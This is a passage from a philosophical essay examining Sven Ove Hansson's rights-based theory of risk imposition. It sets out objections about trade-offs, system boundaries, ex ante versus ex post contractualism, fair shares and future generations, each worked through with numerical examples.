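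### Whether anyone can avoid trade-offs

Fried doubts that any theory can regulate ordinary risks without weighing some people's gains against other people's losses. Ordinary acts carry risks, so protecting people's freedom to act reduces their freedom from harm, and vice versa. Her argument also applies to Hansson, though she directs it at contractualists and mentions him only in a footnote, as an example of a writer who doesn't make clear whether he is discussing permission to impose risks or compensation afterwards.

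Fried imagines a city that plans a stadium worth $10 million a year to its spectators. Four passers-by can be expected to die if the builders spend $1 million on safety, two if they spend $10 million, and one if they spend $50 billion. No amount brings the figure to zero, so somebody has to decide when to stop spending. Fried suspects that any sensible way of deciding will in effect be a cost-benefit calculation.

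Hansson can answer without weighing one person's life against another's entertainment. Suppose a million people walk past the site, share equally in its risks and benefits, and would split the cost of the last improvement. Each would have to pay almost $50,000 to reduce her own risk of death by one in a million. She would surely refuse, so a system that required the improvement would not work to her advantage.

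Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reason similarly when critics accuse them of putting a price on life. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff quotes the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, as explaining that a value of £1,000,000 for preventing a fatality only means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce her risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Cost-benefit analysis and Hansson's rule can therefore lead to the same decision when the people at risk are also the people who gain, but they lead to different decisions when the groups differ, as at the polluting plant.

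Fried's counterpart to that plant is a toxic waste dump near a poor town she calls Poorville. The town could receive compensation, a veto, or offsetting benefits from other risky projects. Hansson's theory relies mainly on the offsetting benefits. Fried thinks some bundling of risks like this is hard to avoid, but asks which of the many risks must stop if a person still loses overall. She also expects opponents of aggregation to abandon the losers once protecting them becomes expensive. Yet she counts rules that are sensitive to unequal expected burdens, as Hansson's is, among the "clearly viable and meaningful alternatives" to conventional aggregation. Her argument is more damaging to theories that reject every trade-off than to his.

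Fried is harsher in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), where she calls cost-benefit analysis "the only game in town" for setting standards for useful but risky acts. Keating challenges that claim in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (2018) and, in a later reply to critics, blames an unstated belief that we must choose between efficiency and a ban on all trade-offs that risk lives. Hansson's theory is a counterexample to that belief because it permits such trade-offs without judging them by total harms and benefits.

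The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends cost-benefit analysis on different grounds. His draft *The Laws of Fear* (2001), which predates Hansson's theory, reviews psychological research on how people think about risk. In his wider work, he argues that cost-benefit analysis corrects people's mistakes, such as overrating vivid dangers and overlooking costs. This is a good argument for estimating risks and costs accurately, but the plant's neighbours may know their risk exactly and still object that they bear it for other people's profit.

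### How much consequentialists can concede

A consequentialist can give extra weight to burdens on people who are badly off. Wikman-Svahn and Lindblom (2018), in *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk*, argue that a theory that does this and also considers people's responsibility for their situation meets many plausible ethical demands on risk management. Such weights could protect the neighbours of the plant but would be unlikely to save the repairman, whose death would have to count more than eleven times as much as a neighbour's. Fried still classes weighted sums as aggregation, because a large enough gain to others can outweigh any burden unless the weights are enormous.

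The Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe allows consent to matter, but in *Teknikbeslut och ofrivilliga risker* ("Technology decisions and involuntary risks", 1997) he denies that a risk is worse in itself for being involuntary. He imagines that the people living at the safest site for a nuclear waste store refuse to have it there, though they do not want a less safe store elsewhere either. Respecting their refusal would lead to the less safe store, which they also oppose, so Munthe rejects an absolute ban on involuntary risks. He names Hansson among those who treat involuntariness as generally relevant, but the article appeared six years before Hansson's theory. The theory can permit the safer store, because the residents may benefit from a fair system that includes it.

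Munthe himself thinks politicians should give consent some weight because ignoring it frightens people, makes them feel overruled and damages trust in democracy. They should even accept somewhat greater total risk for its sake. Munthe (2015), in *The Price of Precaution*, applies a similar idea to dangerous technologies. Precaution means giving up some benefits and creating new risks, and we can accept too much or too little of this. He uses Hansson's term "risk neutrality" for treating equal expected harms and benefits as equally important, and thinks it may be right to give up more than neutrality requires to avoid harm. In the gas leak, however, both choices involve harm, and sparing the repairman means 9.1 more expected deaths.

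Consent matters to Munthe's hedonist only for its effects. Munthe accepts that, on this view, exposing a person to a risk in order to reduce other risks was entirely acceptable if she never learns of it and it never harms her. He adds that a government could not keep such a general policy secret for long, so his advice on public decisions may come close to Hansson's. The two still differ on private cases like the sleeping roulette victim, who has a claim against the player on Hansson's theory even if she never finds out.

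## Whether the conditions for overriding the right are clear enough to apply

Hansson can permit driving, making toast and sending a repairman into danger only if those risks belong to a fair system that benefits the people who face them, so his answers to the earlier objections are only as clear as that condition. Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, criticises Hansson's 2013 wording for leaving open how far a social practice extends and what makes it "justice-seeking". The 2004 condition has similar gaps, and it also leaves open what to compare a person's advantage with and whether to judge it before or after anyone comes to harm.

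A vague condition can still be useful. Courts apply the standard of "reasonable care" every day, though nobody can define it precisely. The objection is more serious if the same risk can meet or fail the condition depending on a choice that Hansson leaves open.

### Where a system ends

Suppose a factory exposes a neighbour to a health risk that counts as 3 units of harm and gives her 1 unit of benefit. Judged alone, it leaves her 2 units worse off and fails the test for overriding her right. If we count it together with another factory, which gives her 4 units of benefit at no risk to her, the pair leaves her 2 units better off and passes, although the risky factory has not changed. Hansson himself noticed that the verdicts of expected utility theory depend on how we group decisions, so he can hardly dismiss the same problem here.

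Hansson's idea of exchange partly answers this. Anna and Bo each tolerate one factory in return for the other. But if the safe factory endangers nobody, it needs no such exchange, and the neighbour would get her 4 units whether or not the risky factory ran. There is then no exchange to justify counting the two together. Hansson could say that activities belong to one system only if people tolerate the risks of one in return for the benefits of another. That would exclude this grouping but not settle harder cases, because such exchanges connect almost everything in a modern economy.

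In 2013, Hansson proposed judging risks sector by sector. As Morgan-Knapp explains, Hansson thought that testing each chemical separately would prohibit too much, since some people never use the products made with it. But if the test covered all of society, regulators in New York would have to consider the risks and benefits of flying for Californians before allowing fracking.

Morgan-Knapp asks why we should assess transport as a whole rather than just roads, or transport without storage. The more damaging objection is that assessing risks by sector can also be too strict. Like the woman under the flight path, the Amish, a religious community opposed to using cars, bear a sector's risks without its benefits. If the existence of people who never use a product is enough to rule out the chemical it depends on, the existence of the Amish should be enough to rule out modern transport. Hansson's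 acceptance clause makes this problem worse, because people who do not use a practice's advantages have not accepted it either.

Morgan-Knapp would instead require those who impose a risk to change the activity until nobody can expect to lose from it. They could make it safer or share more of the benefits. A tax on air travel might pay for schools or medical care for the Amish, and gas companies might pay households near their wells or contribute to a fund for future victims. In the example above, the risky factory could meet this requirement on its own by paying the neighbour slightly more than 2 units, so it would no longer matter whether the other factory belonged to the same system.

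Hansson could adopt this remedy, but he would have to ask for more, because fairness is part of his test for overriding the right. A payment that barely covers the neighbour's loss does not give her a fair share of the gains. Morgan-Knapp concedes that risky industries would tend to move near poor people, because they are cheaper to compensate, and treats redress for past injustice as a separate task for government.

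### Advantage compared with what

Suppose the neighbour's prospects are worth 0 units outside society, 50 with the factory as it is, 51 if it installs a filter and 52 if it closes. She is currently 50 units better off than she would be outside society, but 2 units worse off than she would be in the same society without the factory.

Hansson's examples suggest different baselines for what counts as an advantage. He describes the lower class in his two-class workforce as slightly better off than it would be outside society, but in his traffic example he compares a society where people may drive with one where they may not. If the baseline is life outside society, almost anything counts as an advantage, and only the demand for fairness limits which risks may be imposed. If the baseline is each person's best available option, the right again forbids too much for society to function, because what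 is best for a factory's neighbour is rarely best for its customers.

Comparing a person's situation with a society that lacks only the activity in question seems more sensible, but the result again depends on how broadly the activity is defined. Morgan-Knapp expects to lose from fracking nearby, but would probably be better off with it than with no large-scale energy extraction.

Comparing a risk with lower-risk alternatives avoids some of these problems. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai for the principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a lower one would bring a similar benefit. The neighbour could then insist on a cheap filter but not on closing the factory. This principle fits the duty to make improvements that Hansson and Peterson derive from an overridden right, but Hansson would have to add the principle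 to his condition.

### Before or after the harm

Hansson's wording can mean that a system works to a person's advantage *ex ante*, judged by their prospects beforehand, or *ex post*, judged by what happens to them. Suppose driving kills 10 people a year in a population of a million, all equally at risk. Driving is worth 1 unit a year to each person, and an early death is a loss of 10,000 units. Each person's 1-in-100,000 chance of dying is an expected loss of 0.1 units, so everyone can expect to gain 0.9. By the end of the year, 999,990 people are better off and ten are dead. The system worked to the advantage of those ten *ex ante* but not *ex post*.

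Contractualists have argued about this choice at length, though not in response to Hansson. In Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is permissible if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so small objections from many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's large objection.

Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example discussed in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a separate 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying from the virus. If full health is worth 10 units to each child, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for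 the safer one. Frick would therefore give all of them the risky vaccine, even though about 1,000 will die. He could tell each family that the decision was in their own child's best interest.

Reibetanz takes the ex post view. She argues that if we know somebody will suffer a harm, that person's complaint has its full weight even though we cannot yet say who it will be. If all the children receive the risky vaccine, at least one is almost certain to die, and death is worse than a paralysed leg, so on her view everyone should get the safe one. A defender of this view can also reject Frick's step from Ann to the million, because somebody who chooses for a million children knows that at least one will die, and somebody who chooses for Ann alone does not know that anyone will. Frick assumes that this knowledge makes no difference, which is what the two sides disagree about.

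Rüger objects to Frick with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and a bystander must choose whom he shoots at. One hostage is behind ordinary glass and will die if shot at. The other 25 are behind thicker glass and will survive but be disfigured, which lowers the value of each of their lives from 10 units to 9.5. If the bystander can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, both views protect her. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, the expected value of each hostage's life is about 9.62 if the villain shoots the one and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so Frick's view favours the killing. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should matter, and it is hard to believe that Zeta loses her protection because nobody knows which box she is in.

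There are positions in between. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, for example, proposes to discount complaints by the objective risk rather than by what people know. The opaque glass would then presumably make no difference, because the person behind the ordinary glass would die in any case. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, counts both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live under.

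Endörfer's objection to the ex ante view concerns what we owe to victims. In the example, ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of serious injury from falling debris. Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses an arm. The airlines could have paid everyone at risk $0.50 in advance, or could pay each victim $500,000. Either scheme is worth $0.50 to each person beforehand, so someone who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the second. But it would be callous to tell Jeb that he was owed nothing more than his fifty cents.

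Cai supports guaranteed compensation for victims partly because it would reduce fear. Endörfer replies that a slightly larger advance payment could also make up for the fear. A general duty to help the injured does not save the ex ante view. If the duty covers only emergency care, the view is still callous, and if it is generous enough to make up for Jeb's loss, it also makes air travel acceptable ex post, so the ex ante view loses its advantage of being less restrictive.

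Endörfer therefore prefers the ex post view, on which planes may fly if victims receive enough compensation. But nobody can compensate the dead, so Endörfer accepts that an activity likely to kill somebody would be wrong unless a ban would inflict comparable harm on more people. In the invented case, driving would be permissible only if a ban would cause more than ten deaths a year, for instance by delaying ambulances, or do comparable harm to more than ten people. Accepting this would bring back much of the paralysis Hansson wanted to avoid.

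The ex post view also has a boundary problem. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if somebody is almost certain to suffer it. At the invented rate, a town of 10,000 would have a traffic death in about one year out of ten, while the whole population of a million would have at least one almost every year. The same roads could therefore pass the test if each town is judged separately but fail it if all the towns are judged together. Endörfer adds that a harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has roughly a 1-in-*n* chance of suffering it. But if those risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim in a large group is only about 63 per cent.

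Hansson needs the ex ante reading to decide whether people may drive, since traffic benefits everyone only in expectation. He can still explain better than Frick why Jeb deserves more than fifty cents. On Hansson's theory, Jeb still has his right even when other reasons override it, so those who infringed it may owe him help once he is injured. A system in which victims were denied help that was easy to give would also hardly be equitable. To answer Endörfer fully, Hansson would have to add that people cannot sell this protection for a slightly larger payment in advance.

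### Whether the rule is a contract theory

Hansson rejects contract theories as a solution to the problem of risk. Requiring actual consent would give everyone a veto and so create what he calls "a society of stalemates". Relying on hypothetical consent means predicting what people would agree to, and people differ in their attitudes to risk. The debate over John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) produced no single decision rule that everyone could be expected to follow. Hansson adds that if everyone did use the same rule, the rule rather than the contract would solve the problem.

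This is a good objection to Frick's argument about Ann. Someone who maximises expected value prefers the risky vaccine, but someone who judges each option by its worst outcome prefers the paralysed leg. However, Hansson faces the same difficulty, because he has to say when accepting a small risk of death for some benefit is an advantage. If he lets each person judge by their own attitude to risk, one extremely cautious resident can stop all traffic. If he applies a common standard, he needs the kind of agreement that he says contract theorists have not found.

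Hansson's rule resembles contractualism. He introduces mutual permissions to drive "in the spirit of social contract theory", and he wants a justification that holds for each person at risk. But he starts from a right that people already have, not from what they would agree to, and this affects which risks are permitted. An ex ante contractualist who compares one person's burden with another's can permit flights over a woman who never flies, because her tiny risk is a smaller burden than a passenger's loss of air travel. Hansson requires that she benefit too. His view is closest to Morgan-Knapp's version of contractualism, which also rules out risks that leave anyone worse off in expectation.

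### What share is fair, and who decides

Suppose a plant creates 100 units of net benefit for two groups of equal size, its neighbours and its customers, and the neighbours bear all the risk. The neighbours get 50 units under an equal division, more if people are rewarded for bearing risk, and perhaps less if customers are rewarded for paying for the plant. All three divisions have some claim to be "equitable".

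The 2013 wording requires a practice to be persistently justice-seeking. Morgan-Knapp asks how much concern for justice is enough, who must have it and how they must express it. The criterion also looks circular, because it is meant to determine when a risk imposition is not unjust, yet it requires the imposition to belong to a practice that tries not to impose risks unjustly.

Hansson can avoid this circularity by defining a just practice by how it distributes risks and benefits. For example, his concern for people who are already disadvantaged counts against putting another dangerous plant in a poor town. We can reach that judgment without first deciding whether the plant would violate a particular resident's right. But this approach relies on a theory of distributive justice that the criterion does not supply, so people with different views of justice will disagree about whether the plant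 is acceptable.

In his 2013 chapter on fair exchanges of risk, Hansson discusses justice together with equal influence, which suggests that the people at risk should help settle such disagreements. But under his criterion, their influence must not deprive society of the benefits that justify the risk. A plant's 1,000 neighbours could not each demand a veto, because the plant would then probably never open, but they could demand an elected safety committee if the plant would run equally well with one. If the committee delayed the plant by a month, society would lose some benefit, and on a strict reading the neighbours could not insist on it. It is also unclear whether 501 of them may accept a risk on behalf of the 499 who refuse it.

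Hansson gives more practical guidance in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), a method for preparing policy decisions rather than a reply to critics. An analyst first identifies who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides, then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. For instance, the owners of a polluting plant may decide and profit while bearing none of the risk. Finally, the analyst weighs each person's risks against her benefits and examines distribution, rights and power.

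This makes it harder to overlook the neighbours and would expose many unfair arrangements even without an exact definition of fairness. It helps less when the analyses conflict. A plant might benefit every neighbour and give them a real say, yet leave most of the gains to its owners. The analyst would still need to know how much inequality is too much.

### People outside the exchange

Future generations are a harder case, because they cannot impose risks on us in return. People alive in 2150 will bear risks from the greenhouse gases we emit now, though they will also inherit medicine, buildings and knowledge. Suppose continued use of fossil fuels leaves a person in 2150 with 100 units of inherited benefit and 30 units of climate risk, while a cleaner path would leave her with 95 and 5. Continued use then leaves her 70 units better off than she would be in a world without industry, but 20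 units worse off than on the cleaner path.

Even that comparison may not be available. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policy choices affect who is later born. Under the cleaner policy, this person might never have existed, so it is hard to say that the policy would have been better *for her*. This is a serious problem for Hansson because his rule depends on the advantage to the person at risk.

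The clauses Hansson added in 2013 do not help much with future people. Someone born in the next century will use what she inherits, but her use is poor evidence of acceptance because she cannot decline the climate that comes with it. No one born then can have any influence today. Each of them therefore has as much influence as all of them can have, so the influence clause is trivially satisfied unless representatives can speak for them.

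Climate change is also a mass risk and a novel one. Ordinary arrangements for sharing risk rely on most people escaping harm, so that they can help the few who do not. They also rely on past experience to show roughly what each person gains and loses. A new risk to almost everybody may meet neither condition. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* argues that decisions about risk must allow for gaps in our knowledge and moral uncertainty, as well as uncertain outcomes. One of its proposals is that it is wrong to risk reparable harm on a larger scale than people could realistically repair. A country may be able to rebuild one flooded town but not hundreds at once. Hansson could add such a limit to his rule without first working out everyone's fair share.

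Hansson could also argue that unclear cases count against whoever imposes the risk, since the 2004 rule forbids an exposure unless it belongs to a fair and beneficial system. Long experience may be enough to show this for driving but not for a new technology with worldwide effects, so the vagueness of the condition would be a reason for caution there. But caution can impose risks as well. If governments cut fossil fuels too quickly, some poor people may be unable to heat their homes, and they have the same right against risk as people in 2150. The rule gives no way to choose between faster and slower cuts if neither belongs to a system that is fair to everyone it puts at risk.
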